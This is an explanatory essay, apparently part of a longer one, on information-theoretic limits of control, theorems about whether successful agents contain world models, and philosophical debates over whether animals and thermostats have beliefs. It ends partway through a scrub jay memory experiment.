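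Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Law of Requisite Variety* rejects a popular version of the law, which says that a regulator always needs at least as much variety as the disturbances it faces. Its counterexample is a bacterium that can only increase or decrease its rate of random movement but still copes with a complex environment. *What is a Systems Approach?* (2008) likewise says that the law's way of counting disturbances is the key assumption that must hold in any real application.

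The limit also depends on who counts as the agent. Ashby applied the law to the common claim that Hitler had total control over Germany, and concluded that his control amounted to "just 1 man-power". This is a limit on what Hitler himself could respond to. For the regime, the limit has to include the capacities of everyone who acted for it.

### What feedback can add

Touchette and Lloyd (2000), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, proved a limit that also covers actions that reduce uncertainty on their own. They compared open-loop control, in which the action does not depend on the state of the system, with closed-loop or feedback control, in which it depends on a measurement of that state. If X is the state before the action, X′ the state afterwards and C the state of the controller, then

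H(X) − H(X′) ≤ ΔH_open + I(X;C),

where ΔH_open is the largest reduction in entropy that open-loop control can achieve. Each bit of information the controller gathers therefore removes at most one extra bit of uncertainty.

Suppose a lamp is equally likely to be on or off, and a controller that wants it off can either press a switch that reverses its state or do nothing. Without a sensor, the controller can't change these odds, so ΔH_open is 0. With a perfect sensor, it can press the switch only when the lamp is on, so 1 bit of information removes the 1 bit of uncertainty.

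If the sensor is wrong 10 percent of the time, the same rule leaves the lamp on 10 percent of the time. The remaining uncertainty is −0.1 log₂ 0.1 − 0.9 log₂ 0.9, or about 0.47 bits. The sensor supplies the other 0.53 bits, so the controller removes as much uncertainty as the bound allows.

A button that turned the lamp off whatever its state would achieve more without any sensor. ΔH_open would then be 1 bit, and no information would be needed. Fred would need none either if his control room had a shutdown lever. How much information an agent needs therefore depends on its available actions as well as its uncertainty.

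In a longer paper, *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, Touchette and Lloyd specify that ΔH_open is the largest reduction from any starting probabilities, not just the actual ones. To see why, suppose a sheep is equally likely to be in any of four pens. One command to the dog moves the sheep from pen 2 to pen 1, but leaves it where it is if it is in any other pen. A second command moves it from pen 3 or 4 to pen 1, from pen 1 to pen 3, and from pen 2 to pen 4.

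Either command alone reduces the uncertainty from 2 bits to 1.5. But if the shepherd first learns which pair of pens the sheep is in, she can always get it into pen 1, which removes all 2 bits. Her 1 bit of information and the half bit from a blind command add up to only 1.5 bits. The correct value of ΔH_open is 1 bit, the amount the right command removes once she has narrowed the possibilities to two pens.

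The bound applies to a single action. *Open Problems on Information and Feedback Controlled Systems* (2012) notes a similar result for the physical entropy of systems under repeated feedback. A controller should also sometimes reduce something other than entropy, since a small miss may matter much less than a large one. *Information-theoretic formulation of dynamical systems* (2021) reports that Delvenne and Sandberg extended the analysis to convex cost functions, such as the squared distance from a target.

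### Stabilising an unstable system

In some systems uncertainty grows unless a controller keeps acting. A simple example is

x(t+1) = 3x(t) + u(t),

where x is the distance from the target and u is the controller's correction. Left alone, any error triples at every step.

Suppose x is between −1 and 1, and a sensor can send the controller 1 bit per step. The best use of this bit is to indicate which half of the range x is in. If x is between 0 and 1, 3x is between 0 and 3, and a correction of −1.5 leaves the next x between −1.5 and 1.5. The range is now 1.5 times as wide, and after ten steps it will be about 58 times as wide.

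With 2 bits, the sensor can indicate which quarter of the range x is in. Each quarter is 0.5 wide and becomes 1.5 wide when it triples, so the full range shrinks from 2 to 1.5, a factor of 0.75. After ten steps, the range is less than 6 percent of its original width.

In general, sending R bits per step multiplies the width of the range by 3/2^R, so the range shrinks only if R is greater than log₂ 3, or about 1.585. R is an average, so the sensor can send different numbers of bits at different steps. If it alternates between 1 and 2 bits, it averages 1.5 and the range slowly grows. If it repeatedly sends 2 bits, 2 bits and then 1 bit, it averages about 1.67 and the range shrinks.

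The data-rate theorem extends this result to linear systems with several variables. The eigenvalues of such a system are, roughly, the factors by which it multiplies deviations in particular directions at each step, and those with a magnitude above 1 are unstable. As *Invariance Properties of Controlled Stochastic Nonlinear Systems under Information Constraints* (2019) describes, various authors have shown that stabilising a noise-free linear system over a noiseless channel requires a capacity above

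Σ log₂ |λᵢ|, summed over the unstable eigenvalues λᵢ.

A system with eigenvalues 3, −2 and 0.5 needs more than 1.585 + 1 = 2.585 bits per step. The third eigenvalue adds nothing because deviations in that direction shrink by themselves.

Touchette and Lloyd's bound gives the same figure for the one-variable system. Tripling x adds 1.585 bits of entropy at each step, and no fixed correction can prevent this, so the controller must gather at least that much information per step to stop the entropy from growing. They reasoned similarly about the logistic map, a chaotic system in which every available action spreads nearby states apart.

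Real systems break some of the theorem's assumptions. If random pushes also move x by up to 0.1 in either direction, they add 0.2 to the width of the range at every step. With 2 bits per step the range then settles at a width of 0.8, since 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.2 = 0.8, so the controller can keep x near the target but not exactly on it. If the pushes have no maximum size, a fixed division of the range will eventually fail. *Exact minimum number of bits to stabilize a linear system* (2018) describes schemes that use wider intervals when x is far from the target and narrower ones when it is close.

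The controller may also lack an exact description of the system. Suppose the growth factor can be anything from 2.6 to 3.4, and may change at each step. If x is between 0.5 and 1, the next value before correction is between 1.3 and 3.4. That interval has a width of 2.1, which is more than the original range of 2, so dividing the range into equal quarters no longer guarantees that it shrinks, even though 2 bits is still more than log₂ 3.4. Making the outer intervals narrower solves the problem. With boundaries at −0.57, 0 and 0.57, the new width is at most about 1.94. *Minimum data rate for stabilization of linear systems with parametric uncertainties* (2014) develops a way of dividing the range that minimises the data rate for one-variable systems of this kind.

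Shannon proved that a noisy channel can carry messages with as few errors as we like at any rate below its capacity, but the delay may be long. A controller cannot wait, because an error in its estimate of x triples at every step. Sahai and Mitter show in *The necessity and sufficiency of anytime capacity for stabilization* that the channel's Shannon capacity must still be at least log₂ of the growth factor. But they argue that the right measure is "anytime capacity", which also requires the chance of error about an old message to fall quickly enough over time. In the second part of their work, on systems with several variables, they find that the channel must reliably carry a separate stream of messages for each unstable eigenvalue.

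### Enough information, badly used

Mutual information requires only a correlation between the controller and the world. A metal strip that bends as a room warms carries information about the temperature without believing anything. Whether such a correlation could ever amount to knowledge is a further question. These limits also do not settle whether a successful controller must contain a model of its environment, which the good regulator theorem addresses.

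A controller can also have enough information and fail to use it well. Touchette and Lloyd show this with a controller that subtracts its sensor's reading from the state. Suppose a room's deviation from its target temperature and the sensor's error are independent, and both follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 °C. The sensor then supplies half a bit of information about the deviation. Correcting by the full reading replaces the deviation with the sensor's error, so the standard deviation is still 2 °C. Correcting by half the reading reduces it to about 1.4 °C, which removes half a bit of uncertainty, as much as the sensor supplied.

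The lamp is a more extreme case. A sensor that is always wrong supplies a full bit of information, because its reading determines the lamp's true state. A controller that treats the readings as correct presses the switch exactly when the lamp is off, so the lamp always ends up on. This removes all the uncertainty but leaves the lamp in the wrong state.

Fred's reactor is also almost certain to end up in the wrong state when he types a code at random, so the entropy of the outcome is already close to zero. To find out how much information he needs, we have to calculate his chance of success. If he has one attempt and receives a message that can take m forms, his chance is at most m in ten billion. A message of eight digits can take 100 million forms and raises his chance to 1 in 100. To succeed 99 times in 100, he needs a message with 9.9 billion possible forms, or about 33.2 bits.

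Even that may not be enough. The notice about the prime factor contains all 33.2 bits, but Fred cannot work out the code from it in time.

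## Judging whether success shows that the agent has a model of its environment

A thermostat that keeps a room at 20 °C must get information about the room, but it does not obviously need a model of the room, meaning a structure that corresponds to how the room behaves. Researchers have proved several theorems that an agent cannot succeed without a model, using different definitions of "succeed" and "model". In general, the weaker a theorem's definition of success, the weaker its definition of a model.

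### Conant and Ashby's theorem

In 1970 Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby published a paper whose title claims that "every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". They measured success by the entropy of the outcome, so the best regulator is the one that makes the outcome most predictable.

Suppose a regulator can switch on a heater, open a window, do both, or do neither. In cold weather, only the heater brings the room to 20 °C, and in hot weather only the open window does. In mild weather, the room reaches 20 °C if the regulator does both or neither. A regulator that tosses a coin between these two responses in mild weather regulates perfectly.

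Conant and Ashby's proof starts from the fact that the best regulator always produces the same outcome when the system is in the same state. If a regulator sometimes produced 20 °C and sometimes 23 °C in mild weather, it could lower the entropy of the outcome by always producing whichever temperature was more common overall. The best regulator may still choose randomly between responses, but only if they lead to the same outcome. Conant and Ashby set regulators with such randomness aside as unnecessarily complex. The rest always respond to the same state in the same way, and Conant and Ashby regard this mapping from states to responses as a model.

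The proof therefore establishes less than the title claims. As Virgo and colleagues point out, it shows that the simplest good regulators are models, but not that all good regulators are. The regulator that tosses a coin performs just as well without being a model.

The mapping is also a model only in a loose sense. Richens, Abel and colleagues object in *General agents contain world models* (2025) that it can assign the same response to every state. In a cellar that stays at 20 °C all year, a regulator that does nothing satisfies the theorem, but its responses carry no information about the weather. Even when the responses differ, the mapping contains no prediction of how the weather will change, or of what would happen if the heater came on in hot weather.

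John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, proposed a repair in 2021. His agent observes the system only partly, stores a summary of its observations, and learns which goal to pursue only afterwards. If the possible goals are varied enough, the agent can do as well as possible at all of them only if its summary preserves how probable each state of the system is, given what it observed. For example, a thermostat with a fixed target of 20 °C needs to register only whether the room is too cold. If someone can choose any target after the sensor's last reading, the thermostat has to store the temperature itself.

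### The internal model principle

Control engineers have a related result, the internal model principle, which Bruce Francis and Murray Wonham published in 1976. In the form given in *The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025), a controller that perfectly cancels a whole class of disturbances must contain a copy of the process that generates them.

Suppose a room loses 1 °C every minute through its walls, and each minute the heater replaces half of the room's shortfall from its target. The room settles at 2 °C below the target, because the heater replaces the full 1 °C only at that shortfall. To remove this error, the controller can keep a running total, add a tenth of the shortfall to it each minute, and supply extra heat equal to the total. The total stops changing only when the shortfall is zero, and by then it must equal 1 °C a minute. The controller now contains a number that equals the heat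 loss and, like the heat loss, stays constant without further correction. If the heat loss rose and fell every day, the controller would instead need a component that oscillates with the same 24-hour period.

This copy is necessary only if regulation has to be perfect. A householder who accepts an error of 2 °C can use the simpler controller. A controller that could measure the heat loss directly would not need the copy either, because it could replace the heat as it was lost. Even a perfect controller has to copy only the source of the disturbance, which may be a small part of its environment.

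Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues connected such internal copies with beliefs in *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle* (2025), but they assumed that the controller fully observes the system it controls. A hallway thermostat meant to heat a bedroom does not meet this assumption. The same four researchers dropped the assumption in the theorem of Virgo and colleagues.

### Beliefs that an observer can attribute to any regulator

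A good regulator, in Virgo and colleagues' sense, has a regulating set: pairs of agent and environment states that meet the target and that the two never leave. For each internal state of the agent, an observer can list the environment states that occur with it in this set. The observer can then interpret the agent, whenever it is in that internal state, as believing that the environment is in one of the states on the list. If R is the regulating set, the belief in internal state x is

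ψ(x) = {y : (x, y) is in R}.

These lists count as beliefs only if they change sensibly. After an action, a reasoner starting from one list would work out where each environment state on it leads, then cross out the results that do not fit the new sensor reading. The agent's next list must include every state that remains. It may also include others, which amounts to forgetting.

A thermostat with two internal states, "on" and "off", shows how this works. The room warms by 1 °C a minute when the heater is on and cools by 1 °C a minute when it is off. After each change the sensor reads "cold" at 20 °C or below, "warm" at 24 °C or above, and "middle" in between. "Cold" puts the thermostat in the "on" state, "warm" puts it in the "off" state, and "middle" leaves it as it was. The target is 19 to 25 °C. This system has several regulating sets, including these two:

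| Internal state | Temperatures in the largest set | Temperatures in a smaller set |
|---|---|---|
| On | 19–24 °C | 20–23 °C |
| Off | 20–25 °C | 21–24 °C |

With the smaller set, when the heater is on, the observer interprets the thermostat as believing that the room is between 20 and 23 °C. A minute later, the room must be between 21 and 24 °C. If the sensor then reads "warm", only 24 °C is possible. The thermostat switches to "off", and its new list of possible temperatures, 21 to 24 °C, includes 24 °C, as it should. An ideal reasoner would now know the exact temperature, but the thermostat does not retain this information because its single "off" state must represent all four temperatures.

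The theorem is that every good regulator has such an interpretation. The attributed beliefs always update consistently, and the target is always met according to those beliefs. The proof is short because requiring the system never to leave the regulating set is the same as requiring the beliefs to update consistently.

The result covers so many systems that we can learn little from it about any one of them. Virgo and colleagues apply it to a doorstop, which has only one internal state and therefore one unchanging belief. They call this interpretation trivial and see no need to take it seriously. A detective is at the other extreme, ruling out suspects as the evidence comes in, so the attributed beliefs track what the detective has actually learned. Our thermostat is much closer to the doorstop. In the smaller set, the room is always between 20 and 24 °C, and learning that the heater is on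 rules out only 24 °C.

Besides the target, the observer has to choose where the agent ends and its environment begins, and which regulating set to use. With the largest set, the same thermostat has vaguer beliefs. The environment can also be hypothetical, so a thermostat on a shop shelf can have beliefs about any room that it would regulate successfully if installed there. Virgo and colleagues accept this, and describe the model as part of a stance towards the system, in the tradition of Daniel Dennett. They add that the choice is not arbitrary, because the patterns that make an interpretation possible are real features of the system.

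These are as-if beliefs, and someone who attributes them to a successful regulator claims little more than that it succeeds. Conant and Ashby concluded that there was no point in designing a regulator without first building a model. Virgo and colleagues disagree, because a designer can make an excellent doorstop without modelling anything.

### Recovering probabilities from an agent's choices

Richens and colleagues require much more of the agent, but they also prove that it has a much more substantial model. They define a world model as an estimate, for every state of the environment and every action, of how probable each possible next state is. These probabilities are enough to simulate the environment.

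Their agent receives a goal and chooses actions based on what has happened so far. A simple goal is to reach some state or perform some action in it, either now, at the next step or eventually. Goals can form a sequence, and the number of steps in the sequence is its depth. They can also offer alternatives. For example, a maintenance robot might have to either repair a machine through a series of operations or find an engineer and report the fault.

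The agent need not be perfect. It has a failure rate of at most δ if its chance of achieving each goal, up to some maximum depth, is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. If the best possible robot would succeed at a goal 60 percent of the time, a robot with a failure rate of at most 0.1 succeeds at least 54 percent of the time.

The proof uses the agent's choices on either-or goals as measurements. Suppose a robot faces a stiff door that opens on 30 percent of pushes and then closes by itself. An observer picks a number k and gives the robot two ways to succeed. It can press a blue button and then have the door open at most k times in ten pushes, or press a red button and then have the door open more than k times in ten pushes. The robot must press one of the buttons before it starts pushing the door.

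If k is 2, red is better, because the door has a 0.62 probability of opening more than twice. If k is 3, blue is better, because the door has a 0.65 probability of opening at most three times. A perfect robot therefore switches from red to blue at k = 3, and the observer can estimate that the door opens on three pushes in ten. The observer can recover the whole world model by repeating this for every state, action and result.

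The switch is less informative if the robot makes mistakes. With a failure rate of 0.5, it may press either button as long as the one it presses has at least half the better button's chance of success. It could then switch at k = 2, 3 or 4, so the observer's estimate might be anything from 0.2 to 0.4.

Each push uses up two steps of depth, one to get to the door and push it and one for the result, and the button adds another. Richens and colleagues prove that if p is the true probability and n the maximum depth, the error in the estimate is at most

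√(2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

With a failure rate of 0.1, this gives the following limits:

| True probability | Depth 51 | Depth 501 | Depth 5,001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.105 | 0.033 | 0.011 |
| 0.1 | 0.063 | 0.020 | 0.006 |
| 0.01 | 0.021 | 0.007 | 0.002 |

Enough depth can make up for a high failure rate. An agent with a failure rate of 0.99 up to a depth of 4,501 gives the same guarantee of 0.105 as the agent in the table.

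However, this test works poorly for rare events. At depth 51, the possible error for an event with a probability of 0.01 is about twice the probability itself. This is partly because the bound is looser than necessary, but also because these goals can't separate small probabilities. A door that opens on 1 percent of pushes will stay shut for all 25 pushes 78 percent of the time, so a perfect robot prefers "at most k" even when k is 0. It makes the same choices for every door that opens on fewer than about 2.7 percent of pushes, so its success at these goals is no evidence that it distinguishes a risk of 1 in 100 from a risk of 1 in 1,000. If the rare event were a reactor explosion, we would need to test the robot on other goals or at much greater depth.

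Agents with only immediate goals need no world model in this sense. To make a room warmer by the next minute, an agent needs to know only that switching the heater on is at least as likely to work as leaving it off. This is true if the two probabilities are 0.9 and 0.2, and also if both are 0.5. Richens and colleagues prove that perfect success at every goal of this kind places no limit on any of the environment's probabilities. If all actions had the same effects, every choice would be optimal, so no pattern of choices can rule out any value for these probabilities.

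They also tested a simplified version of the procedure in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and five actions. The agents learned from between 500 and 10,000 steps of random exploration. With goals of depth 50, the average error in the recovered probabilities was 0.157 for the agents with the least experience and 0.034 for those with the most. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee didn't apply to any of them, but the procedure still worked well when the average failure rate was low.

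However, these agents were built to have a model. They estimated the probabilities from experience and used the estimates to plan. The experiment therefore shows that an outsider can recover a model from the choices of an agent that has one, but it does not test whether an agent built without a model acquires one. For the least experienced agents, increasing the depth from 10 to 600 reduced the average error only from 0.171 to 0.155, probably because the procedure was accurately recovering their own poor estimates. Richens and colleagues point out that if an agent is competent by the standard of its own model, the procedure recovers that model, whether it is true or false.

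### Randomising agents and unfamiliar environments

The theorem assumes that the agent never chooses at random. Suppose instead that the robot tosses a coin to decide which button to press and then does its best. The chances of success for the two buttons add up to 1, so the robot succeeds exactly half the time, whatever k is. Its failure rate on these goals is never more than 0.5, but an observer can't learn anything about the door from its choice of button.

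Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, proves that an observer can still recover the probabilities from a randomising agent whose failure rate is below 0.5, but with a weaker guarantee. For an event with a probability of 0.5, a failure rate of 0.1 and a depth of 51, the largest possible error rises from 0.105 to about 0.19. Cifuentes also shows that the agent needs to be competent at far fewer goals than the general statement of the original theorem suggests.

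The proof also requires the failure rate to hold for every goal it uses. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) replaces this requirement with a limit on the agent's average shortfall across structured families of prediction tasks. Each task works like a bet. An agent that does well on average can rarely back the worse side, so it needs an internal state that carries the relevant predictions.

All these agents face new goals in a fixed environment. In 2024 Richens and Tom Everitt proved that an agent able to adapt to a large enough range of changes in the environment itself must have learned a causal model. Adapting to such changes takes more knowledge than pursuing new goals. Suppose that pressing a button always lights a lamp and sounds a buzzer at the same moment. An agent that wants light, noise or both needs to know only what the button does. If somebody then removes the lamp, the agent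 must know whether the lamp's circuit powers the buzzer to predict whether the buzzer will still sound. It cannot learn how the buzzer is powered from how often the light and the noise occur together.

The agent may also not know which environment it is in. Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026) study this case in *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*, using a simple maze called ForkWorld. A corridor leads to a fork, and the agent must reach either the upper or the lower end. In some episodes the controls for "up" and "down" are swapped, and nobody tells the agent. The fork looks the same either way, so any fixed habit works only half the time. An agent with memory can try one control, notice which way it moves, and turn back if necessary.

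Yamin and colleagues prove that if two environments require different actions in a state that looks the same in both, an agent that does nearly as well as possible in each must have different memories there. Suppose the agent always reaches the fork, a wrong turn loses it one unit of value, and it loses at most 0.1 units on average with either set of controls. Ignoring the discount for later rewards, it must turn correctly at least 90 percent of the time in both cases. This is possible only if some collection of memory states is at least 80 percentage points more likely at the fork with one set of controls than with the other.

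A single bit is enough to distinguish the two cases, and it need not contain any information about what each control does. To show that the agent has a model of the controls, Yamin and colleagues need the stronger condition that the memory is good enough to estimate how well each action would do at a range of simple test goals. They show that such a memory also contains enough information to predict approximately what each action will do next.

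They trained agents with different kinds of memory in ForkWorld. They then tried to predict the agent's next position at the fork from its internal state and its action, and compared the results with always guessing the most common next position:

| Agent's memory | Success rate | Prediction error using internal state | Error from guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.19 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| Last three steps | 0.88 | 0.33 | 0.47 |
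| Recurrent network, positions only | 0.75 | 0.17 | 0.46 |
| Recurrent network, positions and actions | 0.78 | 0.28 | 0.48 |

The agents with a memory did much better, and their internal states improved the predictions, while the memoryless agent's did not. But the most successful agent was not the one whose internal state gave the best predictions. Success rates also depend on how well training happened to go. A recurrent network that was told which controls it had still succeeded only 78 percent of the time, so missing information cannot explain its failures. The agent with no memory did worse than the 50 percent it would have scored by always turning the same way, because it often hesitated at the fork until time ran out.

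ForkWorld hides only one unchanging fact from the agent, whereas real environments hide many things that also change. Richens and colleagues say it is unclear what their own agents would have to learn about hidden variables. Cifuentes extends their theorem to partially observed environments, but an observer is unlikely to be able to recover the probability of an event that affects nothing the agent observes or has goals about. For example, a hallway thermostat could achieve every goal about the hallway perfectly without containing any information about the bedroom.

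### Brooks's objection

The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in *Intelligence without Representation* (1991) that the world is its own best model, and that intelligent behaviour can arise from loops of perception and action without the agent learning explicit representations of the world. A robot that turns whenever its sensor detects a wall can cross a room without a map, because it can sense the wall when it needs to. Virgo and colleagues note that research in artificial life has produced many agents that perform their tasks apparently without a model.

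None of the theorems shows that these robots must have a substantial model. Virgo and colleagues can attribute beliefs to them, but those beliefs may be as trivial as the doorstop's. Richens and colleagues' result for immediate goals suggests that an agent can do without a world model if it only ever has to choose the right next move.

The disagreement is about agents that can achieve a wide range of long-term goals. Richens and colleagues argue that any agent trained to do this must learn how its environment works. If they are right, Brooks's approach loses a large part of its appeal, because avoiding explicit models does not avoid the difficulty of learning one.

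But the goals in their proof rule out Brooks's method, because the robot has to press blue or red before it touches the door. If it could push the door a hundred times first, it could start out knowing nothing about the door and still choose well. Many real tasks allow this kind of testing. A doctor, for example, can test for an allergy before choosing a treatment. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that an agent will need to do some learning on the job wherever it cannot feasibly learn a model in advance.

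An agent that investigates first still has to retain what it finds until it acts. This usually takes memory, as it does in ForkWorld, but an agent can sometimes store the information outside itself. If the ForkWorld agent could leave a mark at the fork after testing the controls, the fork would no longer look the same in both cases, and Yamin and colleagues' theorem would not apply. Fred could search through 100 codes without remembering any of them if he crossed each one off a list. Before we infer an internal model from an agent's success, we should check whether the agent could have found what it needed in its surroundings when it acted.

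### Having a model and using it

Even if an observer can recover a model from an agent's choices, the agent may not use one. The robot's designer could have given it a table that lists "red" for k = 0, 1 and 2 and "blue" for k = 3 to 10. An observer could infer from this table that the door opens on about 30 percent of pushes, so the table contains that part of a world model in Richens and colleagues' sense. But the robot only looks up entries and never calculates anything from the probability.

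Richens and colleagues prove that the agent's policy, meaning its whole pattern of responses, encodes a model of the environment. They acknowledge that this doesn't show the agent plans with the model, and they make no claim about what the agent knows.

Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn*, reject the idea that perfect performance is enough to show that a system has a world model, since a program could predict the board in tic-tac-toe by looking up the sequence of moves in a table. They define a neural network as containing a world model if some simple function converts its internal state into a simplified description of the world, such as a robot vacuum cleaner's position on a floor plan. To exclude trivial cases, they also ask whether an equally simple function could have extracted the same description directly from the input.

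A network that contains a model in this sense might not use it. Li and colleagues describe a network with two parts, where one contains the model and the output depends only on the other. Experimenters can test whether the model affects what the system does by altering the internal state and checking whether the output changes to match. If our robot stored the number 0.3 and calculated its choices from it, changing the number to 0.6 would make the robot switch from red to blue at k = 6 instead of k = 3. Changing one entry in the lookup table would alter only one choice.

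Li and colleagues' definition requires only a representation of the current state of the world, whereas Richens and colleagues' definition requires the probabilities of each action's possible outcomes. The vacuum cleaner could have an accurate record of its position but no record of how likely its wheels are to slip on a rug.

Lookup tables become a less plausible explanation of success as the range of goals grows. Cifuentes notes that the number of goals of a given depth grows doubly exponentially with the depth, so a table that covered them all would soon be too large for any machine to store. If a system of limited size succeeds at a wide and unpredictable selection of them, it probably relies on something more compact, and a model it uses for planning is an obvious candidate. This inference is reasonable, but it depends on the size of the system and the variety of the goals as well as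 on the theorems. A high success rate at a few familiar tasks is weak evidence that the system has such a model.

An agent that fails may still have a model. A beginner at chess may know exactly how every legal move changes the board and still lose every game to an expert, because he cannot plan far enough ahead. Richens and colleagues recognise that their procedure can underestimate what such an agent knows, and that examining its internal states might reveal knowledge that its choices do not.

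## Deciding whether an animal or a simple machine has beliefs

An observer can attribute as-if beliefs to any successful regulator, even a doorstop. Most philosophers think real belief requires more, but they disagree about how much.

The philosopher Norman Malcolm described a useful test case in 1973. A dog chases a cat towards an oak, but at the last moment the cat swerves and runs up a maple. The dog doesn't see this, so he puts his front paws on the oak and barks up at the branches. Anyone watching would say that he thinks the cat went up the oak. Malcolm agreed, but he denied that the dog had the thought "the cat went up the oak", because he held that having thoughts in this sense requires language.

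A thermostat can make a similar mistake. An ice cube on its sensor will cause it to switch the heater on in a warm room. Few people would seriously say that the thermostat thinks the room is cold, but it is harder to explain what the dog has that the thermostat lacks.

### What counts as evidence of belief

Interpretivists hold that a system has a belief if the best interpretation of its behaviour attributes that belief to it. In Daniel Dennett's version, the observer assumes that the system is rational, works out what it ought to believe and want in its position, and predicts that it will act accordingly. If these predictions are reliable, the system is a believer. The dog easily qualifies, since we can predict that he will stay at the oak for a while and that he will run to the maple if the cat miaows there. Dennett was also willing to call a thermostat a minimal believer. But attributing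 beliefs to it adds very little, because we can make the same predictions from the rule that the heater comes on when the sensor is below 20 °C.

Donald Davidson was an interpretivist too, but he thought we can establish what a creature believes only by interpreting its speech along with its actions. By his standard, neither the thermostat nor the dog has beliefs.

Representationalists hold that a belief is a stored internal state that has a content and must combine with the system's goals and other beliefs to produce behaviour. The best behavioural evidence of such a state is that the system uses the same information for different purposes. For example, if Malcolm's dog were afraid of the cat, the information that sends him to the oak should make him avoid it. The metal strip in a thermostat carries information about the temperature, but it stores no record of earlier temperatures and can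 only open or close a switch.

Dispositionalists hold that to believe something is to be disposed to act and react as a believer would. In *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots "Believe"*, Schwitzgebel gives the example of believing that plaid dungarees are hideous. Someone who believes this will tend to say so if asked, refuse to wear them, feel revolted when they see them, and think less of a friend's taste for buying a pair. These tendencies hold only if nothing interferes, such as tact toward a sensitive friend. Schwitzgebel compares beliefs to personality traits. An extravert's brain explains why she behaves as she does, but anyone with the same tendencies would be just as extraverted, whatever their brain was like.

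Schwitzgebel argues that we care what people believe because we care what they would do, feel and infer. His opponents, including Jake Quilty-Dunn and Eric Mandelbaum, reply that a scientific account of belief has to describe the mental machinery underlying these tendencies. Schwitzgebel thinks such an account would be a theory of only human or mammalian belief, and would exclude the beliefs of an alien that shared all our tendencies but had different machinery.

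His list of tendencies includes conscious experiences as well as behaviour, so something with no experiences could at best be an in-between case. The thermostat has no experiences, as far as anyone knows, and shows almost none of the listed behaviour. The dog shows much of the behaviour and very probably has some of the experiences, but it cannot say where the cat is.

| Standard | Main evidence | Thermostat | Malcolm's dog |
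|---|---|---|---|
| Dennett's interpretivism | Treating the system as rational gives good predictions | Believer of a minimal kind | Believer |
| Davidson's interpretivism | Speech and action that make sense together | No beliefs | No beliefs |
| Representationalism | Stored information that serves different goals | No beliefs | Probably a believer, depending on how his brain works |
| Schwitzgebel's dispositionalism | A wide pattern of behaviour, inference and experience | No beliefs | Believer or in-between case |

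### Davidson's argument from error

Davidson's reasons for excluding the dog go beyond the practical difficulty of interpreting him. In "Rational Animals", published in 1982, he argued roughly as follows:

1. A creature has beliefs only if it has the concept of belief.
2. To have that concept, it must understand that a belief can be mistaken, because the way it takes things to be may differ from the way they are.
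3. It can get this understanding only by communicating in language.

It follows that a creature without language has no beliefs.

Davidson supported the first two steps with the example of surprise. Suppose I believe there is a coin in my pocket, then empty the pocket and find nothing. To be surprised, he argued, I must notice the contrast between what I believed and what I now believe, which requires a belief about a belief. For the third step, he pointed out that two speakers who respond to the same object can compare their responses. When they disagree, each can recognise that one of them is wrong about a matter of fact. He admitted that he couldn't show this was the only way to acquire the idea of objective truth, but he couldn't think of another.

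The most common objection is that a creature can have a false belief and correct it without ever thinking of the belief as false. When the dog spots the cat in the maple, he leaves the oak. To do this he needs a new belief about the cat, but he doesn't seem to need any belief about his old belief.

Davidson could reply that this makes the dog too much like the thermostat. The heater goes off when someone removes the ice cube, but nobody thinks the thermostat has discovered a mistake. To answer him, his critics need to identify a difference between the dog and the thermostat that does not depend on the concept of error. A good candidate is how the system handles evidence, including whether it stores information, combines it with other information, and abandons a conclusion when it no longer has good grounds for it.

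### Stich's worry about content

Even if the dog believes something, it is hard to say what. As Davidson noted, the oak might also be the oldest tree in sight and the tree the cat ran up last time. It seems arbitrary to say the dog believes that the cat is in the oak but not that the cat is in the oldest tree. The dog may not believe that the cat is in a tree at all, if that requires knowing that trees grow, need water and can burn.

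Stephen Stich argued in "Do Animals Have Beliefs?" (1979) that we can comfortably attribute a belief to a creature only if its related beliefs are broadly like ours, and that a dog's beliefs about trees are not. The dog's internal states explain its behavior much as our beliefs explain ours. But we identify a belief by its content, and no English sentence seems to express the content of the dog's states.

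One reply is that English just lacks a sentence for what the animal believes. In Scientific American's *Chimps Can Weigh Evidence and Update Their Beliefs Like Humans Do*, the animal-cognition researcher Christopher Krupenye says it is unclear how animals without language could represent the propositions that make up human beliefs. The article suggests that chimpanzees may think mainly in pictures. A picture of a cat in a tree has content even though it doesn't specify whether the tree is an oak or the oldest in sight.

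Partial understanding is also common among people. A four-year-old may say that her grandmother lives in Australia without knowing that it is a continent or south of the equator. If we allow that she has a belief about where her grandmother lives, we cannot deny that the dog has beliefs about trees merely because he knows less about them than we do.

We can also narrow down the content of the dog's belief by experiment. If he barks just as eagerly after a squirrel has run up the tree, his belief may only be about a small animal he was chasing. If he ignores a toy cat thrown into the branches, he distinguishes it from a live one. These experiments give us a list of the situations he treats alike, which is coarser than an English sentence but still definite.

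This method works much less well on a thermostat. Its sensor reads 15 °C in a cold room, in a warm room with an ice cube on the sensor, and in a refrigerator, and it responds the same way each time. Dennett suggested that a thermostat with more senses and more ways of acting would have more definite beliefs. If it could also see people shivering and order heating oil, far fewer situations would fit its behaviour.

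### What scrub jays remember

Scrub jays hide food and recover it later. In *Episodic-like memory during cache recovery by scrub jays*, Clayton and Dickinson (1998) tested whether the birds remember what they hid, where, and how long ago. The jays preferred wax worms to peanuts, but only when the worms were fresh.

Each bird hid one food in one half of a tray of sand, and 120 hours later hid the other food in the other half. Four hours after that, it could search the whole tray. In half of the trials, the worms had been hidden for four hours and were still fresh. In the rest, they had been hidden for 124 hours, long enough to rot.

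Three groups of birds had different experiences of old worms during training. One group found that they had rotted. For a second group, the experimenters secretly replaced them with fresh worms. A third group found that they had disappeared, as if another animal had stolen them. In the final test, the experimenters removed all the food and put in fresh sand before the birds searched. This table shows how many birds searched the worm side first:

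| What the birds had learned about old worms | Worms hidden 4 hours ago | Worms hidden 124 hours ago |
|---|---|---|
| They rot | 80% | 0% |
| They are still fresh | 100% | 100% |
| They disappear | 100% | 71% |

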